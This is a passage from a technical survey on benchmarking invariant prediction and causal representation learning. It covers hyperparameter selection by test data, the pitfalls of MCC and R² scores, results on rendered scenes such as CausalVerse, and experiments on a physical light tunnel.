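With test-environment validation, IRM scores 58.5% and ERM 28.7%, a gap of about 30 points. Comparing IRM's score with the 10.0% that ERM gets without test-environment validation would inflate the gap to about 48 points. Even IRM's most favourable score, 58.5%, is closer to guessing than to the 75% limit. In the 2020 version, IRM reached 65.2% and ERM 30.0% under the same validation rule.

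### What choosing by test data can establish

One argument for test-environment validation is that it measures what a method could do, which is useful for research. It helps distinguish a training method that produces no model that avoids the shortcut from a selection rule that misses a good one. The Colored MNIST results separate these two cases for IRM. Test-environment validation can also leak little information, because choosing one of 20 models reveals at most log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits, about the test data.

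The objection to test-environment validation is that a user facing an unfamiliar environment has no labelled data from it. A user who did have such data could do better by training on it than by using it to choose λ. Colored MNIST has 70,000 images, so 20% of one environment is about 4,700 labelled images. A model trained on those images could learn the reversed colour rule and be right about 90% of the time, far more often than IRM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this kind of validation a valid way to benchmark methods. They ask researchers to label such results clearly and to limit access to the test data.

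The objection seems to rule out any claim that a method is ready to use. The reply still justifies publishing the test-selected score as a diagnosis, alongside a score that a user could obtain.

Test-environment validation is not an upper limit on accuracy either. On DomainNet, the largest of the seven datasets, IRM scored 28.0% with it and 33.9% with training-environment validation, though both figures vary a lot between repetitions. Test-environment validation checks each setting only once, which rules out early stopping, so it can't select an earlier version of a model that got worse late in training.

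Krueger and colleagues suggested another option, which is to tune a method on a different dataset whose environments are all available. This leaves the test data untouched, but it works only if good settings carry over to the test dataset. Xiao and Madhyastha's experiments give reason to doubt that they do, since changing the size of the true weights reversed the ranking of IRMv1 and ERM.

### What a fair comparison has to report

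Benchmark reports should state which data were used to choose the hyperparameters, whether the shortcut still predicted the label in those data, which ranges were searched, and which values were chosen. ERM should be tuned with the same selection rule as the methods it is compared with, and each method needs a search large enough for its number of hyperparameters. If the chosen penalty weight λ is close to zero, the method is effectively ERM.

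Researchers should also say how often they looked at test results, including while developing the method and setting the search ranges. Error bars should come from repeating the whole search, because retraining one chosen setting doesn't show how much luck was involved in finding it. The Colored MNIST averages show why scores for each environment matter too.

In a synthetic test, the tester can also easily make a second validation set with shuffled spurious features and report the test error of the model that each set selects. In the invented search, the error would be 6.84 with the original set and 2.56 with the shuffled one, against a minimum of 2.5. Selection would therefore account for 4.28 of the excess error and the method itself for 0.06.

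## Scoring the recovery of hidden causal variables in rendered images

In the linear suite and Colored MNIST, a method passes by predicting a target well on altered test data. Causal representation learning (CRL) aims instead to recover the variables that produced the data. For example, a picture of a cylinder resting on a spring depends on the cylinder's height and radius and on the spring's stiffness. The learner receives only the pixels and has to turn them into a short list of numbers. The tester knows the true values and checks whether a separate number tracks each variable.

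The mixing function turns the hidden variables into the observed data. In the scrambled unit tests it was a rotation, but in an image it is a complicated nonlinear function that the learner doesn't know. Images alone are generally not enough to undo it. For example, if two hidden variables are independent standard normal numbers, rotating them gives a new pair with the same distribution, so the same images fit both pairs equally well. CRL methods therefore need extra information or assumptions, such as environment labels, the order of video frames, several views of one scene, or an assumption that each variable affects only a few others.

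### What counts as recovery

Hidden variables are identifiable if unlimited data and the method's assumptions determine them up to some harmless ambiguity. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, define two common levels:

- **Component-wise:** each learned variable is an invertible function of exactly one true variable. The order doesn't matter, and neither does the scale, so the logarithm of the height is as good as the height.
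- **Block-wise:** each group of learned variables is an invertible function of one group of true variables. Variables within a group may still be mixed together.

Two common scores are the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and R². MCC measures component-wise recovery. The tester correlates every true variable with every learned one, pairs each true variable with a different learned one so that the total absolute correlation is as large as possible, and averages over the pairs. R² suits block-wise recovery and is the share of the true variables' variance that a regression on the learned variables explains.

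The structural Hamming distance (SHD) applies to methods that also estimate the causal graph. It counts the arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to turn the estimated graph into the true one, so lower is better. Because the order of the learned variables is arbitrary, the tester must first match them to the true ones. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) uses the matching that gives the highest MCC.

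### A worked example with two hidden variables

Let H1 and H2 be independent hidden variables with variance 1, and suppose a method learns their scaled sum and difference:

- L1 = (H1 + H2)/√2
- L2 = (H1 − H2)/√2

The learned variables L1 and L2 keep all the information in the true variables H1 and H2, because (L1 + L2)/√2 equals H1 and (L1 − L2)/√2 equals H2. R² is therefore 1. But every correlation between a true and a learned variable is 0.71 or −0.71, so the MCC is 0.71. If H1 is the cylinder's height and H2 is the spring's stiffness, changing L1 alone changes both.

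An MCC of 0.71 is the lowest score that any rotation of two independent variables can get, though it may not look low. An even mixture of d variables scores 1/√d, which is 0.5 for four variables and 0.25 for sixteen, so MCCs from scenes with different numbers of variables are hard to compare.

### How the scores mislead

MCC can be low even when the variables aren't mixed. If L1 = H1³ and H1 is normally distributed, the Pearson correlation between them is only 0.77, although L1 determines H1 exactly and their rank correlation is 1.

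A high MCC can be misleading too, especially when the true variables are correlated, as causally related variables usually are. Suppose L1 = 3·H1 + 2·H2 and L2 = 2·H1 + 3·H2. If H1 and H2 are independent, the MCC is 0.83. If their correlation is 0.9, the same mixing gives an MCC of 0.98. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, state as a general rule that the MCC of such mixtures approaches 1 as the correlation does. The sum-and-difference pair is an exception. Its MCC falls to 0.60 at a correlation of 0.9, because the difference between two nearly equal variables is almost unrelated to either of them.

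R² has a similar weakness, because it can be high for a variable that the model has not recovered. If H2 ← 3·H1 + noise, and H1 and the noise both have variance 1, a perfect copy of H1 predicts H2 with an R² of 0.9, even though it contains no information about the noise. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that R² measures predictability, not identifiability. In the paper's simulation, a model that captured one of three related variables had an R² of 0.998 for that variable, and 0.75 and 0.80 for the other two.

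Yao and colleagues propose a score called T-MEX. For each pair of a true and a learned variable, it tests whether the two remain dependent once the other true variables are known, and it counts the results that contradict the theory. When they mixed the other two variables into the good model, R² for the intended variable fell only to 0.94, but T-MEX rose from 0.12 to 2.00, or one error for each added variable. The score relies on a statistical test that can be unreliable with little data.

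Different papers also use the name MCC for different calculations. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) finds the highest nonlinear R² that any single learned variable achieves for each true variable, then averages these values. For normally distributed variables, this would give the sum-and-difference pair 0.5 instead of 0.71. Joshi and colleagues use a version that averages only over matched pairs, so a model that recovers one variable out of ten and drops the rest scores 1. They also find that MCC gives high scores to pure noise when there are few examples, including 0.83 in one of their tests.

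### Earlier datasets and the complaint about them

Computing any of these scores requires knowing the true variables, which collections of real photographs rarely include. Researchers therefore render images from variables they have chosen. The table is based on a comparison in *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025).

| Dataset | Images | Hidden variables | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DIdent | 275,000 | 10 | Rendered 3D scenes |
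| Causal3DIdent | 277,000 | 10 | Rendered 3D scenes |
| CausalCircuit | 120,000 | 4 | A robot arm and an electronic circuit |

These datasets have few variables, simple objects and no motion. Causal3DIdent was still used in 2026, but some methods now score close to the maximum on it. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) reports recovery scores between 0.96 and 1.00.

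Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, object that researchers mostly test new CRL methods on synthetic data that they generate to fit each method's assumptions. Such tests can confirm that the theory works when its assumptions hold, but they reveal little about what happens when they don't. They exempt rendered scenes from this criticism because nobody designed those scenes around one method. However, they consider the scenes too artificial to show which assumptions hold in reality, so they built a physical experiment for that purpose.

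### How CausalVerse is built

CausalVerse has 24 scenes with between 3 and 129 hidden variables each. Chen and colleagues generated about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos. (Their paper gives the number of video frames as 3 million in one place and 300 million in others.) The scenes belong to four domains:

- **Static images** (4 scenes) show a person in different rooms. There are 19 variables, such as weight and clothing style.
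- **Physical simulations** (10 scenes) show springs, refracted light, falling objects and collisions. Four scenes consist of images and six of videos.
- **Robotic manipulation** (5 scenes) shows robots working in places such as a kitchen or a study.
- **Traffic** (5 scenes) shows vehicles in five simulated towns.

To make an example, the simulator samples some variables, calculates the others from the causal graph and renders the result. In the falling-object scene, the speed and height of the object at each step follow from their previous values and gravity:

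- speed ← previous speed + g·Δt
- height ← previous height + previous speed·Δt + ½·g·Δt²

Here the downward direction is negative, Δt is the time between steps, and the choice of object affects only its appearance. The graphs for physics and robotics follow physical laws, and those for traffic follow rules such as stopping at red lights. Chen and colleagues made up the graphs for the static images and acknowledge that those graphs don't describe real causes.

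Users can also change the simulation. They can put the same person in a different room, which changes the pixels but not the variables of interest, or set gravity to 4.9, 9.8 or 14.7 m/s² to create three environments. Users can therefore run a method on data that violate its assumptions and then on data that satisfy them.

### Results on images

Chen and colleagues first tested four kinds of CRL method on three physical scenes without adjusting the data to suit any of them:

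- **Sufficient change** uses differences in the variables' distributions between environments. It needs at least 2n + 1 environments for n changing variables, and there were only four views.
- **Mechanism sparsity** assumes that each variable affects few others, which the scenes don't guarantee.
- **Multiview learning** looks for what different views of a scene share, and aims only at blocks.
- **Contrastive learning** trains a network to tell different kinds of data apart.

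A supervised model that learned from the true values served as a reference. The table gives averages over the three scenes.

| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the four methods kept most of the information but didn't separate it into the listed variables, while the fourth, mechanism sparsity, lost most of it. Chen and colleagues excuse the contrastive method's low MCC because, they say, it too aims to recover only blocks. Gamella and colleagues, who tested the same method, describe its goal as recovering the individual variables and their graph. If they are right, the low MCC means the method fell short of its goal, though on data that don't meet its assumptions.

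The MCCs may also be low because physical laws tie many of the listed variables together. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a circuit whose temperature, resistance, current and voltage have only two degrees of freedom. The CausalVerse scenes have the same property. In the slope scene, a ball rolls across a table and up a ramp. The ball's starting speed, its roughness and the ramp's angle determine the other four variables (two friction coefficients, a later speed and the distance travelled).

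If a model recovered the free variables perfectly and its remaining outputs were noise, its MCC in the slope scene would be 3/7, or 0.43, even though it had recovered all the information there is to recover. The table compares such calculated values with the scores of the sufficient-change method.

| Scene | Listed variables | Free variables | MCC from free variables alone | Sufficient change, MCC | Sufficient change, R² |
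|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on the slope | 7 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| Cylinder and spring | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Light refraction | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

The close agreement may be a coincidence. The R² of 0.84 in the refraction scene shows that the method lost some information there. A model can also score above the calculated values if its other outputs happen to track the dependent variables. But an MCC of 0.44 in the slope scene does not prove that a method mixed up the variables. The supervised model avoids this problem because its training targets include the dependent variables, so the gap between 0.58 and 0.99 probably overstates how much the unsupervised methods missed.

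### Too few environments and wrong labels

Chen and colleagues then used the static images to test what happens when the environments are uninformative. They ran the sufficient-change method with four rooms, a single room, and wrong room labels.

Using one room, which gives the method almost no information about the environments, lowered its scores slightly. Wrong environment labels lowered them much more, with R² falling to −6.77. A negative R² means that the predictions are worse than always guessing the average, and here the error was nearly eight times the variance of the true variables. The supervised model, which learns from the true values, still had an R² of 0.69.

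They also rendered a new version of the spring scene, with 40,040 images and enough views to meet the 2n + 1 requirement. The method's MCC clearly improved. This pair of experiments is more informative than the ranking of methods because it changes one assumption while keeping the method and the kind of scene the same.

### Results on video

The first results on video were worse. Chen and colleagues tested five methods on a falling-object scene and a robot scene and found MCCs of 0.17 to 0.25. R² was between 0.49 and 0.65, so the methods also lost a good deal of information. The two scenes have different numbers of variables, and the objects in the falling scene are small and hard to see.

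In October 2026, Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick reported much higher scores in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*. They trained a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, on the videos and froze it. They then trained a small network to estimate the hidden variables from the diffusion model's internal features, using time or other side information. Two versions of this approach use older training objectives called TCL and GCL. The table compares MCCs from the two papers, with the TCL version of the new approach in the TCL row.

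| Method | Falling object, 2025 | Falling object, 2026 | Robot, 2025 | Robot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDOL | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| CaRiNG | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| TDRL | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| TCL | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| iVAE | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

The GCL version scored 0.70 and 0.68. The improvement is large, but iVAE, a 2020 method that Sandilya and colleagues used as a baseline, improved just as much. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from the experimental set-up, such as the side information, rather than the new approach. The falling-object scenes in the two papers may also differ.

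R² was close to 1 for TCL, GCL and iVAE in both scenes. Together with an MCC of about 0.7, this resembles the sum-and-difference example. Sandilya and colleagues accept that their learned variables don't correspond one to one with the physical ones.

They nevertheless recovered the causal graph of the falling object perfectly, with an SHD of 0. This was possible because the researchers aligned the learned variables with the true coordinates before estimating the graph, which undoes most of the mixing if R² is close to 1. They also told every method how many direct causes each variable has. With this help, even CaRiNG found about 80% of the arrows, despite its MCC of 0.13. Yao and colleagues likewise warn that mixed variables can produce a perfect SHD, so a graph score should be reported with an MCC.

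### The effect of the training task

A CRL method combines a causal constraint with an ordinary training task, such as reconstructing the image. Li and colleagues kept the constraint fixed and changed only the task. They used the sufficient-change method on images of the slope scene and TDRL on video of the robot scene.

| Training task | Images, MCC | Images, R² | Video, MCC | Video, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
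| Contrastive learning | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Grouping similar examples | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Filling in hidden parts | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.72 |

Depending on the task, the MCC varied by 0.24 on images and 0.28 on video, more than the 0.19 gap between the best and worst unsupervised methods in the slope scene in 2025. A ranking of causal constraints may therefore depend on which task each constraint was paired with, much as the ranking of invariance methods depends on tuning. Li and colleagues offer no theory of which task suits which constraint.

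### What recovery gives invariant prediction

Invariant causal prediction can't work with single pixels, but it could use hidden variables recovered from them. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) presents a three-phase method whose first phase recovers the hidden variables up to their order and a simple transformation of each.

However, recovering the hidden variables doesn't by itself produce an invariant predictor. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, the inputs already are the true shape and colour, so copying them would give an MCC of 1, but ERM still uses the colour. A method also has to determine which variables have a stable relationship to the label.

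Invariant prediction also doesn't need full recovery, so MCC can be too strict a score for this purpose. If a method learns one block that mixes the animal's shape and size and another that mixes the colour and brightness of the ground, the mixing lowers the MCC, but a classifier can still use the animal block and ignore the other. R² can be too lenient, because it can reach 1 even when the animal and the ground are mixed in the same learned variables. Such variables are little help to a method that selects inputs, which is why subset search failed on the scrambled unit tests.

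### What invariance gives recovery

Comparing environments can also help to find hidden variables. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) shows that many causal representation learning methods do this. They require part of the representation to stay the same across environments or views and to keep enough information about the data. These two conditions together recover the invariant variables in blocks. The variables that change are generally not identifiable, except in special cases such as when they are independent of the invariant ones.

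Invariance can't separate the variables within a block without further assumptions. If Y ← H1 + H2 + noise in every environment, a model that learns only the sum H1 + H2 is a perfect invariant predictor, but the sum doesn't show how much each variable contributed. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (Bing, Wahl and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that invariance alone is not enough to identify hidden causal variables. A method could therefore pass every test of invariant prediction and still rightly get a low MCC.

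The two fields are easy to confuse because some researchers use "causal representation learning" for invariant prediction itself. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, for example, want features that predict well in new environments, and mostly test them by accuracy on shifted data. Their starting point is that the right invariance depends on the causal structure:

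| Causal structure | What should stay the same across environments |
|---|---|
| The label causes the features | The distribution of the features for each label |
| The features cause the label, and a hidden variable affects the features | The distribution of the label given the features |
| A hidden variable affects both the label and some of its effects | The overall distribution of the features |

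Enforcing the wrong condition can remove useful information. For example, the condition in the last row would discard the causes in Example 1 of the linear suite, as domain-adversarial training would. Behnam and Wang's method measures how badly each condition fails and gives the most weight to the one a predictive model can satisfy. The method requires environments that differ in enough ways to tell the three structures apart.

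## Tests on a real optical experiment

Images from a real camera never follow equations exactly, as rendered scenes do, so Gamella and colleagues tested causal representation learning methods on images from a physical device whose settings they controlled. None of the three methods they tested recovered the settings reliably, and two did no better on a clean simulation of the device.

### The light tunnel

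The light tunnel is one of two "Causal Chambers" that Gamella developed with Peters and Bühlmann, two of the inventors of ICP. Light from red, green and blue LEDs passes through two polarizers to a camera. The polarizers are filters on rotating frames, and each lets through only light vibrating in one direction. Other sensors measure infrared and visible light at three positions, the current drawn by the LEDs, and the angles of the polarizers.

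A computer sets the brightness of each colour and the two angles. These five inputs are the hidden variables, and the tunnel is the mixing function that turns them into images and sensor readings. The graph from inputs to readings is known from the physics. Any causal links among the inputs are artificial, because the researchers choose the equations that generate the input values. The experiment therefore tests a method's assumptions about the mixing function, but not its assumptions about how hidden variables influence each other.

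The physics is simple. Pixel brightness is roughly linear in the LED settings, except in the overexposed centre of the image. By Malus' law, the polarizers scale the light by a factor proportional to

cos²(θ1 − θ2) + a small constant,

where θ1 and θ2 are the two angles. Ignoring the constant, all the light that can pass does so when the angles are equal, half of it at a difference of 45 degrees, and none at 90 degrees.

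This dimming depends only on the difference between the angles, so angles of 30 and 0 degrees dim the light as much as 60 and 30. The individual angles are visible only in a faint ring of reflections from the polarizer frames. Even so, a small network trained on 5,000 images labelled with the true inputs predicted all five inputs on new images with an R² of 0.976, so the images do contain the information needed to recover them.

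The tunnel's noise distinguishes it from most simulators. The LEDs flicker 2,000 times a second, and this flicker interacts with the camera. The sensors add errors too, and turning the polarizers changes the relative strength of the two kinds of noise. Theories of causal representation learning often assume either no noise or noise that is added to the image regardless of the inputs, and neither assumption holds here.

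For comparison, Gamella and colleagues built a noise-free simulator. It computes the sensor readings from equations and generates the images with a small neural network trained on 108,900 real images. They could then run each method on both real and simulated data with the same inputs.

### Contrastive learning

The contrastive method assumes that the hidden variables follow linear equations with Gaussian noise, and for each variable it needs an environment with an intervention on that variable. Gamella and colleagues met these conditions with six environments of 10,000 images each: one without interventions, and five in which they shifted the average of one input in each.

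The table gives the average results over five training runs for this method and for CITRIS, a time-series method. The MCC measures one-to-one recovery, and the structural Hamming distance counts errors in the graph.

| Method | Score | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | MCC (best is 1) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive | Structural Hamming distance (best is 0) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
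| CITRIS | Average R² for the intended variable (best is 1) | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS | Highest R² for an unintended variable (best is 0) | 0.62 | 0.64 |

On simulated images, the contrastive method nearly succeeded. The distance of 2.0 corresponds to one wrong arrow, because Gamella and colleagues keep as many arrows as the true graph has and count a reversed arrow as two errors. (Someone studying an unknown system couldn't choose the number of arrows this way.) On real images, almost four arrows were wrong on average, and the graph varied greatly between training runs. The MCC of 0.285 is also very low, since it would be about 0.45 even if every learned variable were an equal blend of five uncorrelated inputs.

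Poor tuning doesn't seem to explain the failure, since the method's score stayed between 0.18 and 0.36 across 54 combinations of settings. Gamella and colleagues suggest that the method fails because noise makes the interventions too hard to detect. That is plausible, but the simulator also smooths out fine details of the reflections. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would show how much of the drop comes from noise alone.

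### Multiview learning

The multiview method looks for the inputs that different measurements, or views, share. The camera image depends on all five inputs. A second view, made up of the current and the first two pairs of light sensors, depends only on the colours. Each angle sensor is a separate view that depends on one polarizer.

Gamella and colleagues present the main results as a chart, but they also list scores from their search over settings. The table shows one typical combination of settings.

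| Views compared | Inputs they share | R² for the shared inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and light sensors | Red, green, blue | 0.81, 0.71, 0.88 |
| Camera and first angle sensor | First polarizer | 0.38 |
| Camera and second angle sensor | Second polarizer | 0.38 |

The method recovered the colours fairly well, even though different colour settings can give similar readings in the second view, which violates one of its assumptions. It did not recover the polarizer angles, although that task looks easier because each angle sensor reports its angle almost perfectly. The angle-sensor network learned the angles, but the image network did not. When trained on labelled data, the same image network predicted the angles with an R² of 0.993, so it was capable of representing them.

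The R² scores also need careful interpretation. In the comparison between the camera and the light sensors, the second polarizer's angle had an R² of 0.64, higher than the 0.38 it had when it was the shared input. The light sensors give no direct information about that angle, but the researchers' equations made the inputs correlated, so the colours alone help predict the angle.

### CITRIS

CITRIS learns from a sequence of images, with labels showing which input, if any, the experimenters changed at each step. For this test, the brightness of the red light and the angle of the first polarizer followed random walks. The green light's brightness moved toward the red's, and the blue's moved toward the green's. The second polarizer turned toward the first polarizer's angle when blue was brighter than red, and away from it otherwise. The training sequence had 80,000 steps.

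CITRIS assigns a group of learned variables to each input, but these groups contained almost no information about their assigned inputs, and at least one contained a good deal about a different input. Correlation between the inputs can't explain this, because Gamella and colleagues computed the scores on extra data in which they drew all five inputs independently.

They left out the step of the original procedure that uses the true values to select the best model, because a user wouldn't have those values. The scores recorded during training did not indicate that this omission mattered. Even the best combination in their search reached an average R² of only 0.19 for the intended variables.

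### What the simulation can separate

A method can fail because the data violate its assumptions, or because training doesn't find the solution the theory describes. The researchers generated the inputs to satisfy each method's assumptions, so the real mixing function was the main remaining possible source of a violation. The contrastive method did well once the simulator replaced that function, which suggests that the real function violated one of the method's assumptions.

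Multiview learning and CITRIS did about as badly on the simulated images as on the real ones, so noise in the real images can't be the whole explanation. The theory behind CITRIS also allows for noise. Missing information is an unlikely explanation too, since the contrastive method could hardly have reached an MCC of 0.891 on the simulated images if the angles could not be recovered from them.

Gamella and colleagues conclude that both methods probably suffer from a combination of wrong assumptions and failed optimization. They looked for bugs by repeating experiments from the original papers and asked the inventors of two of the methods for help. They could not rule out that a different network architecture or more data would have helped.

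They later corrected the paper after discussions with Francesco Locatello, one of the inventors of the multiview method, and his colleagues. The main changes fix a wrong statement about R² and clarify that different inputs produce different images. If two settings gave the same image, no method could recover the individual angles.

Gamella and colleagues treat only failure as informative. They argue that a general method should handle such a simple system, so one that fails here will probably fail on harder ones, but success here does not guarantee success elsewhere. The argument is strongest for noise, which every real sensor has. It is weaker for the polarizers, because few systems encode two variables mainly through their difference and leave the remaining information in a faint ring. CITRIS had done well on synthetic images that look far more complex. Testing CITRIS on only the three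 colours, which the researchers suggest as a next step, would show whether the angles are the main obstacle.

### Predicting sensor readings with few target examples

Researchers can also use the tunnel to test prediction under shift, with sensor readings as the inputs. In these tests, ICP beat ordinary regression in one strongly shifted environment, but another invariance method did worse than ordinary classifiers when the target itself changed. The methods that did best in both cases also used data from the test environment.

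In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) consider a user with plenty of training data and a few labelled examples from the new environment. They start with a small example in which X1 and X2 cause Y, and Y causes X3 and X4. All noise terms have variance 1. Only X1 shifts between the training environments, but in the new environment X1, X2 and X3 each shift by t.

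| Inputs used | Squared error in the new environment | At t = 0 | At t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2 + t² | 2 | 11 |
| X1 and X2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1, X2 and X4 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 1.33 |

(The formula in the first row follows from their equations.) ICP returns only X1, because every set that contains X1 passes its test. X1 is a cause, so ICP's guarantee against false causes holds, but the predictor based on X1 does worst of all because it ignores the shift in X2.

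Kostin and colleagues therefore keep all the sets that ICP accepts and use the labelled target examples to choose among them. They first discard models that do clearly worse than one trained on the target examples alone. They then average the remaining models, discard those that differ too much from the average, and repeat.

The number of target examples needed to tell a good model from a bad one is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in their target errors. Kostin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably do much better. At t = 3, the target error is 0.83 higher with all four inputs than with only X1, X2 and X4. At t = 1.3 the difference is only 0.02, so telling the two models apart takes about 40 times as many examples, but choosing the wrong one also does little harm.

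The task in the tunnel was to predict the infrared reading of the first light sensor from other measurements. The three training environments, with 10,000 examples each, were the normal state, an intervention on the first polarizer, and a changed exposure time for the second infrared sensor. In the test environment, the exposure time of the first visible-light sensor was different.

Ordinary regression on the pooled training data had the largest error. Anchor regression, a compromise between ordinary regression and a stricter requirement of stability, had the next largest, followed by ICP. The new procedure had a low error with few target examples, and with more it did better than picking the model with the lowest error on those examples. Kostin and colleagues plot the errors, averaged over 50 runs, but give no table. They set two constants in the procedure by a rule of thumb that worked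 best in practice but may not satisfy their theorem.

The choice of environments explains much of this ranking. In the sensor equations of Gamella and colleagues, each extra step of exposure time doubles a reading. The visible and infrared sensors at the first position measure the same light, so one predicts the other very well until the exposure changes. Neither training intervention affects the first visible-light reading, so comparing the training environments can't reveal that this reading is an unreliable predictor. ICP's advantage here probably comes from its generally conservative selection of inputs.

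Kostin and colleagues also extend the approach to the tunnel's images. They use a frozen CLIP model, a network pretrained to match images with text, to turn each image into features. They then fit a linear model on those features for each subset of the training environments, and use target examples to help choose among these models.

### Causal regularization

*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) uses the tunnel to study whether its method recovers causal coefficients. It uses gene data, rather than tunnel data, to compare the method's predictions with those of ordinary regression.

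Their method needs two environments and has a penalty strength γ. At γ = 0 it is ordinary regression on an equal mix of the two. As γ grows, its weights approach the solution of a set of linear equations built from the differences in variances and covariances between the environments. For the original three-variable example, with e² = 1 and 4, these equations are

- 3·α1 + 3·α2 = 3
- 3·α1 + 6·α2 = 6

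The solution is α1 = 0 and α2 = 1, which uses only the shortcut X2. If the noise in Y stays fixed and the variances of X1 and of the noise in X2 rise from 1 to 4, the right-hand side of the second equation becomes 3 and the solution is X1 alone. The method therefore finds the cause only under extra conditions, which Berarducci and colleagues state in a theorem. Like risk extrapolation, it selects the shortcut when the noise in Y changes.

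For the gene data, the training set contained cells with and without interventions, and the test set contained cells with 417 other interventions. Ordinary regression had the lower error in about 75% of the test environments when trained on all 12,605 training cells, but in 23% when trained on only 100 cells from each training environment.

This reversal may be due to the mere presence of a mild penalty rather than to invariance, since almost any mild penalty can help when data are scarce. Cross-validation chose a weaker penalty for the small sample (γ = 0.28) than for the full one (γ = 1.93), and the gain came with the weaker penalty. Comparing the method with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and ignores environments, would help to settle this.

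### When the target itself changes

In *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, Goddard and Xiang (2026) drop ICP's assumption that nothing intervenes on the target. They rely instead on effects of the target that respond to it in the same way in every environment.

Suppose a sensor reads 10 on average when a light is dim and 30 when it is bright, in every environment. If unlabelled readings from a new environment average 25, the share p of bright cases must satisfy 10·(1 − p) + 30·p = 25, so p is 0.75. Goddard and Xiang apply the same calculation separately for each value of the other relevant inputs. With three classes, they need at least two such effects, or an assumption about the form of the class probabilities.

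The task in the tunnel was to classify the brightness of the green LEDs into three levels. Each of the three environments restricts the brightness to a low, medium or high range. Each run trained on two environments and tested on the third, using 750 of the 1,000 examples from each, and there were 1,000 runs for every choice of test environment.

Their method, with neural networks as its components, was the most accurate in all three cases. Logistic regression and an ordinary neural network reached at most about 50% when the test range was low or high, and 25% when it was medium, where guessing among three equally likely classes would give 33%. Stabilized regression, which Pfister and colleagues designed to find the stable blanket, did slightly worse than these ordinary classifiers. This is unsurprising because it also assumes that the target's mechanism stays fixed.

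The comparison favours the new method because only that method uses unlabelled data from the test environment. Goddard and Xiang cite existing methods that use such data to correct for changed class proportions, but don't include them in the experiment. They also don't explain how the three brightness levels relate to the three ranges. If the levels and ranges coincided, the training data would contain no examples of the class being tested. The 50% accuracy of the ordinary classifiers suggests that the levels and ranges overlap only partly, but the amount of overlap affects how hard the task is.

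## Whether datasets of natural shifts test invariance

In the light tunnel, the experimenters knew which settings they had changed, but datasets of natural shifts come from different hospitals, cameras or drawing styles, and usually nobody knows which relationships differ between them. On the image datasets in DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned ERM was about as accurate as any other method they tested. Results were similar on WILDS, ten real-world datasets that include satellite images and tissue slides. These results mean either that shortcuts do little harm in practice or that these datasets do not test for them.

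### Accuracy on the line

Accuracy on the line is the pattern in which models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on shifted data. To look for it, researchers train many models on the same environments and plot each model's accuracy on new examples from those environments against its accuracy in a different environment. They usually rescale both axes with the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into 2. If the points lie close to a rising line, improving a model on familiar data tends to improve it on shifted data too.

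If models gained accuracy by learning shortcuts that fail elsewhere, the models most accurate on familiar data should do worse on shifted data. One large study found no such trade-off on any of its datasets, which seems to be evidence against harmful shortcuts. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) did find one, on the tissue slides of Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. They also note that many benchmarks recommend choosing models by their accuracy on familiar data, which favours the shortcut wherever such a trade-off exists.

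### When a shift exposes a shortcut

In their 2025 audit of benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues argue instead that the pattern arises because most popular datasets contain no shift that makes the shortcut harmful. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), describes a version of these conditions in which the correlation between the spurious features and the label must reverse, or its signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough.

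A small example shows how large the shift must be. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The invariant feature is the label plus normal noise with variance 1. The spurious feature is m times the label plus independent noise with variance 1, and m is 2 in training. Three models give the spurious feature a weight of 0, 0.5 or 2, add the invariant feature, and predict the sign of the sum. A weight of 2 gives the highest possible training accuracy.

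| Value of m | Weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (training) | 84.1% | 96.3% | 98.7% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 86.8% | 81.4% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
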